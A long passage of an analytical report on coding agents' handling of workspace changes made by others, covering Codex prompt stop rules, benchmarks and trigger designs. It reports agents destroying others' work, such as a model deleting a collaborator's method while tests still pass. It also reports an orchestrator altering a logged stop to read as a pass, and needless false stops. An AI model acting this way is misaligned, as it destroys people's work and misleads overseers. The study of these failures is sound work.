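The methods so far concern files, but an agent's task can also depend on a row in a database or a step in a plan that another agent has since revised. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) propose recording everything each task reads or writes, wherever it is, and call this record the task's footprint. Two tasks conflict if one writes an item that the other reads or writes.

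State can be divided into three scopes. Agent-local state includes the agent's context, tool calls and private files, and only the agent can observe it. Orchestrator state is the plan and the status of each task. The orchestrator, the program that hands out tasks to several agents, keeps this state and can log and undo any change to it. External state covers repositories, databases and web services. Everyone with access can see it, and changes to it may be impossible to undo.

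Agents rarely declare in advance what they will read, so Mraz and colleagues suggest recording whatever an agent observes through its tool calls and its task description. Each task would also have an identifier, which it would include in every call to a tool or outside system. When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's identifier would nest inside the parent's. The harness could then treat a subagent's edit as the parent's own change, but as an external change for another subagent working in parallel.

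The main example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. One task removes an argument from a central component, and three parallel tasks then update the code that used it. Two of these three work on separate packages but write to the same test file, and one version of the file silently replaces the other. The tests still pass, although some no longer check what they should.

In trials of this task, Mraz and colleagues used a plan that fixed the order of tasks but did not account for what each task read and wrote. It took about 40% less time than doing everything in sequence, but it caused errors. They then gave the failed plan back to the planning model to find the missing dependencies. The new plan ran without failures and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential version. This suggests that the dependencies matter, but it doesn't show that software can record them during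 a run, because the planner identified them from a failure that had already happened.

Nobody has built the whole system, and two parts of it look doubtful for the `billing.py` case. First, the scheme treats unstaged files (edits not yet marked for the next commit) as local to the agent and visible only to it, but the developer's correction is also an unstaged edit, made in a directory the two share. Second, the scheme relies on tool calls, and their records can miss changes just as any write log can. For example, the record of a call to `git commit` does not list the files that a hook reformatted. Still, a complete set of identifiers would make the developer's edit stand out, because an ordinary editor attaches none.

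### "Made by the user"

OpenAI's prompt forbids the model to revert changes it did not make, "since these changes were made by the user". This assumption is often true when one developer works with one agent. Even when it is false, it is a sensible default for deciding whether to revert a change. For example, leaving a formatter's changes in place does little harm.

The rule works less well as the basis for a stop, because it has the agent ask the user a question that assumes they know about the change. If a second agent made the change, the user may have no idea what it is for. They might reasonably answer that the edits aren't theirs and can be deleted, and the second agent's work would be lost.

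Some reports describe agents and tools mixing up each other's work. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, Cursor's reply says files were lost because parallel subagents shared one working tree with no limits on where each could write. Their edits collided, and an unattended recovery attempt then ran destructive Git commands. Another thread, *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, describes an agent running GPT 5.2 in Cursor that made the opposite assumption to the Codex prompt. At the end of nearly every task, it compared the repository with Git's records, mistook edits by the user or another agent for unintended changes, and tried to revert them.

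Automated tools can also flag the agent's own changes as conflicts. In *Can you explain how conflicting changes are determined?*, a Cursor user describes asking the AI to create a file, which the AI then modified. Cursor asked for the user's confirmation, although the user had not edited the file. The user wondered whether this was because Git ignored the file, because the AI had created it through the terminal and not with a tool, or because the user had opened it to view it. The second guess would be another case of the incomplete-log failure, since the log would not include the file's creation. The third would mean that Cursor had mistaken a read for a write. Any of the three is possible, and users have to guess when an interface flags a conflict without naming the suspected author.

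Sometimes the editor itself may have made the change. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session. A reply in the thread said Cursor's checkpoints are not meant to cause this, since they are separate from Git and use neither command. Whatever the cause, the user had not discarded the changes.

People make the same mistake even with more time and better tools. In March 2026, a Claude Code user reported that their uncommitted work was vanishing every ten minutes and blamed Claude Code. The next day, Bob (2026) repeated the charge in a blog post, *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, and called the evidence thorough. Git's local history contained more than 95 resets at ten-minute intervals, and a test edit disappeared on schedule. The user had also monitored running processes and found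 Claude Code active in the repository, but no separate Git program.

The user later traced the resets to a tool of their own, not Claude Code. They were running the tool locally for testing, and it was set to the same directory. At every cycle it reset the directory to match the remote copy, discarding all uncommitted edits to tracked files. The evidence had established what happened and when, but it pointed to Claude Code only by elimination, because no one had seen another possible cause. The user had checked for Git processes ten times a second, but a Git command can start and finish between two checks. A monitor that recorded the process ID with each write, as fanotify does, could have pointed to the real source at the next reset.

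## How current agents respond when others change the workspace

Most agents do badly on three benchmarks that test how they handle changed or out-of-date code, although the strongest models lose very little on one of them. In two of the benchmarks, both from 2026, experimenters change a repository while an agent is working in it. The third, which is older, gives the agent out-of-date code from the start. These results matter because a stop rule would mostly add delay if agents reliably noticed other people's edits and worked around them.

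### Conflicting edits from a mistaken user

Tan and colleagues built the SWE-Touch benchmark on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the repository and a description of the issue. It solves the task if the tests that failed because of the issue now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

For each task, Tan and colleagues prepared a wrong edit in three steps:

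1. Three models attempted the task. The lines that all of them had changed, or failing that had read, marked the code that mattered for the repair.
2. A separate agent running GPT 5.5 wrote a small edit near those lines, based on a plausible but mistaken idea of how the code should work. The edits changed seven lines on average.
3. Tests checked that the edit did not solve the task, that the known correct repair did, and that the two together failed.

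Of 200 sampled tasks, 150 got an edit that met all these conditions. For another 42, the correct repair no longer fitted the code after the edit, so nobody could test the two together, but Tan and colleagues used these edits anyway. The remaining eight tasks got only a message.

The harness inserted the edit when the agent read or changed the relevant code. It also delivered a message, written by GPT-4o, in which a simulated user claimed to have made the edit and asked the agent to build on it. The edit and the message could each arrive up to three times. If the agent had removed the edit, the harness tried to put it back, and in the third message the user insisted that the agent stop reverting it.

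The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. Rounding explains the small mismatches in the last column.

| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
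| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The mean loss is 7.7 points. A model's score when working alone is a poor predictor of its loss. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max have solo scores about a point apart, but MiniMax loses almost three times as much.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 look almost unaffected here, but these tasks are short, and the correct repair changes only about 13 lines. Tan and colleagues also tried 25 tasks from DeepSWE, where the correct repair changes 730 lines on average. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT 5.5 lost 8. With two runs per task, those losses amount to only five and four runs out of 50, and neither model lost anything on 25 tasks from a third collection, SWE-Bench Pro. It is too early to say whether the strongest models cope with such edits in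 long tasks.

### Conflict or interruption

The losses could come from the wrong code, the user's insistence or the interruption itself. Tan and colleagues tested the first two separately on four models, with one run per condition. The table gives the change in points compared with the model working alone.

| Condition | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages without edits | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
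| Edits without messages | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| Both | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 |

Messages alone had no consistent effect, while silent edits hurt all four models. Announcing the edit helped only GLM 5.1. This is discouraging, because an agent that is told about an edit doesn't have to detect it or work out who made it, only decide what to do about it. However, the messages also described the wrong code as correct. A neutral notice that the file had changed might have worked better.

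To test whether interruption alone lowers scores, Tan and colleagues gave seven models a compatible edit, a piece of the correct repair too small to solve the task by itself. The average score fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the same models with conflicting edits. Tan and colleagues conclude that the conflict lowers scores, not the presence of someone else's code. They are probably right, but the comparison isn't exact, because the compatible edit arrived once and the conflicting one up to three times. The compatible edit also gave the models part of the answer, which could hide a small drop caused by the interruption. Still, agents that halted on every external change would stop for many edits they can handle.

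### Keeping the wrong code

Tan and colleagues then audited all 526 runs in which a model failed a task when the user made conflicting edits but had solved it when working alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the affected code. GPT 5.5 assigned these labels rather than human reviewers. Two independent passes agreed on 93.9% of the runs, though both used the same model and may well share the same mistakes.

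The models failed in different ways. MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the conflicting code in more than 70% of their audited failures. Claude Opus 4.8 kept it in 17.2% of its failures and wrote a wrong replacement in 37.9%. Models that removed or revised the edit more often in their failures tended to lose fewer points overall. However, in a separate sample of 90 runs, agents acted against the last edit in 64, and 18 of those still failed.

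Two of the published cases show agents making opposite mistakes. In the first, GPT 5.5 inspected the changes with Git to avoid accidentally reverting the user's edit, then built on that edit, which was wrong, and failed. In the second, the user correctly told Claude Opus 4.8 that the file had changed, but the agent took the messages for a prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent follow someone else's instructions, and ignored them. It wrote the correct fix but never removed the user's code, so the final file contained the fix followed by three copies of the wrong edit.

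Whether keeping the edit counts as a failure depends on the standard used. SWE-Touch uses hidden tests, but the user had told the agent up to three times to keep the edit, and OpenAI's Codex prompt forbids the model to revert changes it did not make. An agent that obeyed either instruction would often fail the tests. With a real user, the agent would do well to ask, because the user's edit contradicts their own request.

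### Changes the agent has to preserve

The conflicting edits in SWE-Touch are always wrong, unlike the developer's correct rounding fix in `billing.py`. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests changes that the agent has to adapt to or preserve.

In each test, the agent first works on a repository task for a set number of actions. The test software then saves the workspace, the agent's history and its settings, and runs the agent twice from that saved state. It changes the workspace in only one of these runs. The other run shows whether the agent could have finished the task without the change, though the runs can also differ by chance because a model can act differently each time it starts from the same state.

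The 120 scenarios cover 12 kinds of change, with ten scenarios for each, including edits by users and collaborators, replaced processes, new tool interfaces, revised goals and outdated test results. Every change matters to the task and leaves at least one way to complete it. Huang and colleagues introduced the change at nine different points in each scenario, which makes 1,080 pairs of continuations for each of 17 systems.

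A continuation succeeds only if the agent completes the task, preserves other people's valid work and avoids forbidden side effects. After a change, the agent must also look at the current state before its first edit. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the six systems with the highest undisturbed scores. "Both", which Huang and colleagues call paired success, counts the pairs in which both continuations succeeded, plus those in which the agent had correctly finished before the change was due.

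| System | Undisturbed | With change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35 | 24.79 | 20.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01 | 18.33 | 16.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76 | 16.09 | 14.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22 | 12.56 | 11.30 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41 | 12.09 | 8.20 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37 | 10.29 | 8.83 |

All 17 systems did worse with the change. The strongest systems lost the most points, unlike in SWE-Touch, but the stricter checks make the two benchmarks hard to compare. For the four strongest, paired success was 11.93 to 20.05 points lower when the change came at the last three positions than at the first three. Huang and colleagues don't explain this, but a later change makes more of the agent's context and finished work out of date.

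Success rates differed widely between kinds of change, which the averages don't show. Agents did best when a user added valid code in the area where the agent was working, the situation closest to the `billing.py` case. Kimi-K3 reached 63.50% paired success there, and Claude Fable 5.1 60.80%. When a collaborator changed something the agent's code depended on indirectly, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.30%.

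In one successful run, GPT-5.6 Sol was adding a power operation to Druid, a database system, when a maintainer replaced the list of operations with a registry protected by locks. Instead of stopping, the agent read the new code, added its operation to the registry and left the locks in place.

All 17 systems scored zero on stale evidence, where a result describes an earlier state, and on changes to the agent's tools or session. Sixteen also scored zero on changes to running processes and other resources.

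The zeros for paired success are weaker evidence than they look, because paired success requires the agent to succeed both with and without the change. Huang and colleagues publish two detailed cases for each kind of change, all run with GPT-5.6 Sol. In all four cases about stale evidence and tool or session changes, the agent also failed in the undisturbed continuation, so the change alone can't account for these zeros.

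The checks can also require steps with no obvious counterpart in ordinary programming. In one stale-evidence case, the agent had to add a package to a version report in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. It switched its source of task evidence from an outdated version back to the current one, made the edit and passed the task's tests. It still failed the case, partly because it had not queried the source again after the switch.

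### Passing all the tests after deleting a colleague's work

In one Django task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make the framework drop pairs of database steps that add an index and then remove it. While the agent worked, a collaborator added a method that controls when such steps may cancel each other out. The agent first called this method in its own code, but later deleted the method and compared the index names directly. All 39 of the task's original tests passed, and only the check for preserved work found that the collaborator's method was missing.

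A version check would not have prevented this, because the agent had used the method before deleting it and so was not working from a stale read. The test suite would not have warned anyone either, since the original tests did not cover the collaborator's addition. A developer who merged the work because the tests passed would have lost that addition without an error message, as in the `billing.py` example.

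An agent can fail a preservation check without destroying anything. In another scikit-learn case, the agent made the requested change correctly, but the run failed because the agent also added a test to a file outside its permitted scope. In most projects, an extra test would be welcome. Huang and colleagues don't report how many preservation failures were similarly harmless.

### Giving the agent current information

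Huang and colleagues gave five systems three kinds of help in responding to a change, adding them one after another: a notice of the change, a read-only refresh of the current state, and the removal of all dialogue from before the change. Together, these raised paired success by 5.98 to 8.71 percentage points, to between 10.89% and 17.54%. The best of the five still scored lower than GPT-6 Astra did without help.

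Removing the old dialogue brought the largest gain in four of the five systems, including 5.50 points for MiniMax-M2.7. The fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, gained slightly more from the refresh (2.89 points) than from the removal (2.63). This fits the results for Concord, where repairing the agent's context worked better than notifying it. But Huang and colleagues always added the notice, the refresh and the removal in the same order, so removing the dialogue might achieve less without the other two.

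Giving agents more tokens made little difference. Each continuation normally had a budget of one million tokens. Raising the budget to four million helped a little, but raising it from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points in every system.

### How often agents ask for help

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SyncMind*, measured how often agents ask when their knowledge is out of date. They took Python repositories and rolled one function back through its Git history to a version that no longer worked with the rest of the code. They did this before the task began, so the agent didn't see a change partway through. The agent had 30 turns to find the outdated function and update it.

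In each turn, the agent could explore the repository, propose a solution or, in half of the experiments, question a collaborator. The collaborator was another language model that had the full history of the update and the correct solution. The evaluation used 300 cases from 21 repositories and seven models from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, recovering in 28.18% of cases alone and 33.70% with a collaborator. The two Llama 3.1 models recovered in at most 2.67% of cases alone.

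Agents that had a collaborator asked for help in only 1.21% to 4.86% of their turns. Guo and colleagues call this a low willingness to collaborate, but the percentages make it look somewhat lower than it is. One question in a 30-turn run is 3.3% of turns, so the highest rate could mean one or two questions per run, which is not obviously too few. But DeepSeek's rate, the lowest, means that most of its runs contained no questions. Halving or doubling the price of a question changed the rates by less than half a percentage point.

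Agents tended to ask questions earlier in successful runs. Depending on the model, they asked 86% to 100% of their questions in the first half of successful runs, compared with 56% to 98% in the first half of failed runs. Asking early may help, or agents that understand the problem sooner may both ask sooner and succeed more often.

In a further test, GPT-4o mini received complete instructions for the repair at the start and succeeded in 86.33% of cases, compared with about 4% when it worked alone. Because the instructions were complete, this is an upper limit on what help can achieve. A developer's answer to "did you change this file?" would contain much less information.

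### How the benchmarks score an agent that stops

Neither SWE-Touch nor SWE-Shift gives credit for stopping to ask. In SWE-Touch, agents worked through a shell and tests determined their score, so an agent that halted before finishing the repair would get the same failing score as one that had overwritten everything. The simulated user could respond to a question in the next scheduled message, but it was instructed to defend the edit and express no uncertainty. Tan and colleagues list clarifying questions among the behaviours for future work.

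In SWE-Shift, a missing repair fails the task check, and a continuation without verified success scores zero. One detailed case comes close to a justified stop. While working on Bytes, a Rust library, GPT-5.6 Sol found that someone had cancelled the task after an external operation had already taken effect. It reversed the operation, confirmed the reversal and finished without editing the code. That seems a sensible response to a cancellation, but the evaluator failed the run because the requested repair was missing and the workspace still contained changes that should have been removed.

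SyncMind let agents ask questions but didn't require them to stop working until they got an answer. The three benchmarks therefore can't show whether a hard stop would have saved more work than it delayed. Nobody appears to have published the experiment needed to test this, which would give the same agents the same changes with and without the rule. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that uses content hashes to detect outside changes to files. The check was on in every condition, so the results don't show what it contributes.

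### A stop rule in daily use

The closest thing to a direct measurement is *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, in which Abdo and Brom (2026) studied logs of their own use of Claude Code on nine pieces of work, including a Fortran solver, two books and the paper itself. A main agent, the orchestrator, gave each task to a subagent along with a list of the files it could change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the path, size and modification time of every file in the project folder with a baseline from the start of the round. If a file differed from the baseline and no completed task had listed it, the orchestrator was supposed to record the change and stop the round.

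The rule existed only as an instruction, and the orchestrator both ran the checks and judged the results. It flagged 11 of the 247 logged checks and stopped the round in four.

| Source of the change | Checks flagged | Rounds stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| File-synchronisation program | 6 | 3 |
| Orchestrator's own edits outside any task | 3 | 0 |
| Build files rewritten by a test command | 1 | 0 |
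| Subagent's unrequested syntax check | 1 | 1 |

None of the four stops protected a person's edit, and at least three were false. One was over a temporary file, another over changed timestamps on files whose size had not changed, and a third over cache files that the subagent itself had created. In the fourth, the synchronisation program had restored an older version of a build product.

In another flagged case, the orchestrator logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the log entry to a pass. The script changed the wrong row, so the original entry survived. The orchestrator kept working anyway and checked the next block four minutes later, with no message from the users in between.

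Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analysed logs it had written itself. They had no comparison without the rule, so they couldn't measure how much damage it prevented. The count of 11 is also too low, because the full set of entries includes other undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as acceptable.

The check also missed a case much like the one in `billing.py`. During a round, Abdo and Brom went online and edited a book chapter that one of the tasks was allowed to change. Because the chapter was on the list of permitted files, the check attributed their edit to the agent.

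## Choosing which changes should stop the agent

Abdo and Brom's trigger condition was broad enough that a file-synchronisation program could set it off, but the users' own edit did not. A more useful trigger depends on how the change affects the agent's work, or on what the agent is about to do to the change.

### Four trigger conditions

The broadest trigger stops the agent after any external change in the workspace, whether the change corrects a typo in `README.md` or rewrites `billing.py`. Nobody has to judge whether a change is relevant, so this trigger misses only changes that the harness fails to detect or wrongly attributes to the agent.

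A narrower trigger stops the agent only when a file it has read or edited changes. The harness can check this automatically if it records which files the agent reads. STORM applies much the same condition to each write, but it rejects the write and lets the agent continue. How much the narrower trigger covers depends on what counts as a read. If the agent searches the whole repository for a function name, the harness could count every file as read or only the lines the search returned. The trigger also misses changes in files the agent should have opened but didn't. For example, the developer may have just added a file containing the helper function that the agent is about to write.

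The agent can instead stop only if a change conflicts with the task, meaning that its planned code would not work alongside the change. The model usually has to judge this, because it depends on what both pieces of code are for. This trigger ignores harmless edits to files the agent has read, but it would not prevent the original `billing.py` accident. The rounding fix and the refactoring are compatible, so the agent would not stop, and its whole-file write would still erase the fix.

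The last trigger halts the agent only if its next action would destroy someone's change. The harness can often check this without calling the model, by comparing the external changes with the lines or files the action would overwrite. This works for an edit or a `git reset --hard`, but not for a shell script whose effects the harness can't predict. The trigger also misses changes that the agent's edit doesn't overwrite but that break the program.

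The table applies the four triggers to changes a developer might make while the agent refactors `billing.py`. The agent has read only `billing.py` and `tax.py`.

| Developer's change | Any external change | File read or edited | Conflict with the task | Next action destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a typo in `README.md` | Stop | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Adds a comment to `tax.py` | Stop | Stop | Continue | Continue |
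| Renames a function in `tax.py` that the agent's new code calls | Stop | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| Fixes the rounding in `billing.py` just before the agent overwrites the file | Stop | Stop | Continue | Stop |
| Raises a limit in `refunds.py` just before the agent runs `git reset --hard` | Stop | Continue | Continue | Stop |

The rename, the rounding fix and the new limit are the changes that matter. Only the broadest trigger stops the agent for all three, but it also stops the agent for the typo and the comment. Combining the conflict and destruction triggers would stop the agent for just the three that matter, provided it recognised the conflict. A read-based trigger can't replace the destruction trigger, because one Git command can wipe out edits in files the agent has never opened.

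Not every useful stop requires a person's help. After rereading the files, the agent could call the renamed function by its new name or include the rounding fix in its refactored file. It needs to ask the developer only if it can't tell from the files what to do, for instance if the task description and the developer's edit require different rounding rules.

### The clauses of the Codex prompt

The clauses near the stop rule in OpenAI's Codex prompt point towards narrower triggers than the rule itself, which looks like the broadest. In the prompt for gpt-5.3-codex, OpenAI first warns the model that the worktree may be dirty. The model should ignore changes in unrelated files and never revert them. If the changes are in files it has touched recently, it should read them carefully and work with them. The stop rule comes shortly afterwards in the same list. In a separate part on autonomy, OpenAI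 tells the model not to end its turn with clarifying questions "unless truly blocked". OpenAI later repeats that line and adds that every run should end with an edit or with an explicit blocker and a targeted question.

These clauses lead to different decisions in ordinary cases:

| Change | Dirty-worktree clauses | Stop rule, read literally | "Unless truly blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer edits `README.md` during the work | Ignore it | Stop | Continue |
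| The developer fixes `billing.py`, which the agent has just edited | Work with the fix | Stop | Continue |
| `tax.py` has edits from yesterday, and the agent knows this from the start | Leave them alone | Continue | Continue |
| `tax.py` has edits from yesterday, and the agent first notices them halfway through | Leave them alone | Stop | Continue |
| The developer deletes the function that the agent is supposed to refactor | Work with the deletion | Stop | Ask |

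Only the edits the agent knew about from the start get the same treatment under all three clauses. OpenAI doesn't specify which clause takes precedence. An unexpected change arguably counts as being blocked, which would reconcile the stop rule with the instruction to keep going. Even then, the agent would have to both ignore the README and stop for it.

In the original prompt of September 2025, the instruction to stop and ask how to proceed is also in tension with the rules for one approval setting. If the user has set approvals to "never", OpenAI forbids the model to ask for approval to run commands and tells it to do its utmost to finish before handing back. Asking how to proceed is not quite the same as asking for approval, so an agent could technically stop and ask without breaking that ban, but it would have to leave the task unfinished. With approvals set to "on-request" and the sandbox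 on, the model must seek approval before running a potentially destructive command that the user did not explicitly ask for, such as `rm` or `git reset`, so the prompt already includes a trigger based on the agent's next action.

### Changes made before the task and during it

The most natural way to reconcile the clauses is by when the changes appeared. The dirty-worktree clauses would cover changes that were there when the agent started, and the stop rule would cover changes that appear later. The wording supports this reading, since OpenAI writes of "existing changes" in the dirty-worktree clauses and begins the stop rule with "While you are working".

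The clause about recently touched files doesn't fit this reading well, because an agent that has just started hasn't touched any. It makes sense if "start" means the start of each turn, since the agent may have edited `billing.py` in the previous turn and the developer may have changed it again before sending the next message. But in a single long run, the clause still wouldn't apply to any files.

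The agent also can't tell old changes from new ones without a baseline, and the prompt contains no instruction to record one at the start. An agent that first runs `git status` halfway through the task will have to guess which changes were there before it started.

The timing of a change is also a poor indicator of its harm. A rule based on timing would stop the agent for a typo corrected one minute into its turn, but let it work around a function deleted one minute before the turn began.

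OpenAI may have had a narrower rule in mind. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, describes extra prompting in the Codex command-line program that makes the model clarify "conflicting edits" with the user before proceeding. The stop rule is the only line in the prompt that fits this description, but it covers all unexpected changes, including those that don't conflict with anything. The reading by time fits the prompt's wording best, but stopping only for conflicting edits is closer to the stated purpose.

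### How OpenAI narrowed the rule

The instructions for each model are in the Codex repository and ship with the command-line program. According to OpenAI's description of the program, Codex uses them unless the user's settings name a different file. Whether the stop rule applies therefore depends on which model the user chooses.

| Model | When to ask the user about an unexpected change |
|---|---|
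| GPT-5-Codex | Always |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Always |
| GPT-5.4 | If it directly conflicts with the current task |
| GPT-5.5 | If it makes the task impossible to complete |

In the instructions for GPT-5.4, OpenAI kept the opening words of the rule but replaced the order to stop immediately. The new wording tells the model that the user probably made the changes or a program generated them, and to continue the task unless there is a direct conflict. This also removes much of the problem with formatters, since the agent no longer has to ask the developer about reformatted lines. OpenAI kept the old rule for GPT-5.3-Codex in the repository version that introduced GPT-5.4.

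According to a copy that a user posted online, the GPT-5.5 instructions are narrower still. The model should assume that changes it did not make came from the user or from generated output. It should ignore them if they are unrelated and work with them if they affect the task. The instructions no longer treat changes noticed during the work differently from changes in a dirty worktree.

The difference between "conflicts" and "impossible" matters for edits like those in SWE-Touch, where a simulated user inserted wrong code that contradicted the user's own request. An agent that noticed the contradiction should ask the user under the GPT-5.4 instructions, but should work with the edit under the GPT-5.5 instructions because the task is still possible. Under the newer rule, the agent wouldn't ask even though the user's answer would be especially valuable.

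Meanwhile, the restriction on destructive commands became stricter. The September 2025 prompt required approval for them in only one approval mode. The GPT-5.3-Codex prompt bans them in every mode, and the instructions for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 keep that ban. OpenAI has cut back the rules that stop the agent when it notices a change, but has kept the rules that stop it because of what it is about to do.

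OpenAI's advice for a later generation of models is similar. *Using GPT-6.2* is a guide for developers who build on OpenAI's API, so Codex does not necessarily use its sample prompts. One of them tells the model to stop for clarification only when the scope of the task changes significantly, something concrete blocks it, the user needs to make a decision, or an action would be irreversible or destructive. Another encourages the model to create separate worktrees and resolve merge conflicts by itself. None of the sample prompts mentions unexpected changes.

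Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* shows the original rule still unchanged in a file that came with version 0.148.0-alpha.5 of the Codex program.

OpenAI gives no reason for narrowing the rule, but better training may be part of the reason. According to the system card, Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to revert such edits. A model that already preserves edits has less need to stop. But GPT-5.3-Codex had that training and OpenAI still gave it the broad rule, so training can't be the whole explanation.

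### Steinberger's rules

The developer Peter Steinberger, who posts as steipete, runs several agents in one repository and has published the rules he gives them. *Agent rules for git* (steipete, 2025) has no general instruction to stop at an unexpected change. The agent must stop when it is about to remove something:

- It may revert a file only if the change is its own or the user has explicitly requested the reversion.
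- It must ask before deleting a file to get rid of a type or lint error (a complaint from an automatic code checker), because another agent may be editing nearby files.
- It needs an explicit written instruction in the conversation before it runs a destructive Git command. If it is even slightly unsure, it has to stop and ask.
- If a Git operation leaves it unsure about other agents' unfinished work, it has to stop and coordinate with them.

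Under these rules, an agent can work beside other agents without halting, as long as it doesn't try to remove anything of theirs. The rules also address the `git commit -a` problem, in which an agent commits someone else's edits under its own name. The agent must check `git status` before each commit and list by name the files it has touched. This works only for whole files, so if the developer and the agent have both edited `billing.py`, the commit still includes the developer's lines.

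The rules protect against an agent that knows it is deleting someone's work. They do much less against a stale read, since an agent that overwrites `billing.py` from an old copy doesn't know it is removing anything. One recommended command also interferes with other agents. To commit a new file, the agent first runs `git restore --staged :/`, which unstages every file in the repository. This doesn't change the files themselves, but another agent about to commit staged work would have to stage it again.

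The instruction to "coordinate" is also hard to follow. When a commenter asked how the agents were supposed to do it, steipete replied that you should just give them different tasks. Another commenter asked a Codex agent which other Codex agents were running, and it answered that it could see only its own session. Without a shared message channel or a list of running agents, an agent's only way to follow the instruction is to ask the user.

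### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how likely harm has to be before a stop pays. Let $p$ be the probability that continuing destroys or conflicts with someone's work, $L$ the loss if that happens, and $c$ the cost of stopping. Continuing costs $pL$ on average and stopping costs $c$, so the agent should stop when

$$pL > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

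| Cost of stopping, $c$ | Possible loss, $L$ | Stop if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 hours | 6.25% |
| 15 minutes | 100 hours | 0.25% |
| 8 hours, waiting overnight | 4 hours | 200%, so never |

With a 15-minute stop and four hours of work at stake, the 6.25% threshold means a trigger could produce 15 needless stops for every useful one and still break even. None of the four stops in Abdo and Brom's logs protected a person's edit, but if one stop in 16 were useful, four useless stops in a row would still happen about 77% of the time.

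The formula applies only when a stop averts the whole loss. A stop often averts less, because the agent may already have done some of the damage or the user may give a bad answer. If a stop averts half the loss on average, the threshold doubles to 12.5%.

It also assumes that $c$ and $L$ are in the same unit. This matters in the overnight case, because eight hours of an idle agent are not worth eight hours of a developer's time. If the developer values the agent's lost night at one hour of their own work, the threshold is 25%, and stopping can be worthwhile. The value of $c$ falls further if the agent can ask a question and do work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits, which OpenAI supports for GPT-6.2 through a special tool.

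If the developer has committed the correction, $L$ is small, because restoring the correction takes a few minutes once someone notices it is gone. For uncommitted edits, a harness can reduce $L$, and make the stop less necessary, by saving a copy of the changed file before the agent continues.

Nobody has measured $p$ in real use, and it varies with the agent. In SWE-Touch, conflicting edits lowered GPT 5.5's score by 1.3 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 11.0. These drops reflect failed tasks, not lost edits, so they are only a crude substitute for $p$. If we used them anyway, GPT 5.5 would fall below the 6.25% threshold and DeepSeek V4 Pro above it, but with 100 hours at stake, both should stop.

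The calculation also leaves out the option of rereading the file, which takes the agent seconds. The agent should take quick precautions like this first, then compare the remaining chance of harm with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 6.25% and rereading lowers the chance of harm from 10% to 2%. An agent choosing only between stopping and continuing would stop, but one that rereads the file first should continue.

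### Broad or narrow

The best argument for a broad trigger is that agents are poor judges of which changes matter. In most of the audited SWE-Touch failures, the agent left the user's wrong code active. In SWE-Shift, GPT-5.6 Sol used a collaborator's new method and then deleted it. A conflict trigger relies on the judgment that failed in these cases, while halting at every external change does not. Newer models don't necessarily stay closer to what the user wants. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates were low for both.

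The argument for a narrow trigger is that most external changes probably do little harm. Compatible edits barely lowered scores in SWE-Touch, and if users contribute code in more than half of sessions, a broad trigger could halt agents constantly. In the formula, the time lost to all these stops counts against the benefit of the rare useful one.

A narrow trigger seems better overall, provided the harness and the model divide the work. The harness can compare an edit with other people's changes before applying it, so protecting those changes doesn't have to depend on the model's judgment. This would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from deleting the collaborator's method, as long as the harness kept a record of whose lines they were after the agent had read them. The model would then reread the file and judge only whether a change conflicts with the task. It will sometimes get this wrong and build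 on a bad edit, but both people's code will still be in the file for the developer to find and repair.

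## Putting the rule into instructions, training or software

A trigger condition has no effect until a model or a program applies it during the work. A developer can write the condition into the agent's instructions, the company that makes the model can train it to stop when the condition is met, or a programmer can build a check into the harness. This choice determines whether the model or the harness carries out each step between the developer saving a change and the agent stopping.

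| Step | Instruction | Training | Software check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the change | The model, if a tool result shows it | The model, which may have learned to look more often | The harness, before each write |
| Attribute it | The model | The model | The harness, from its write log |
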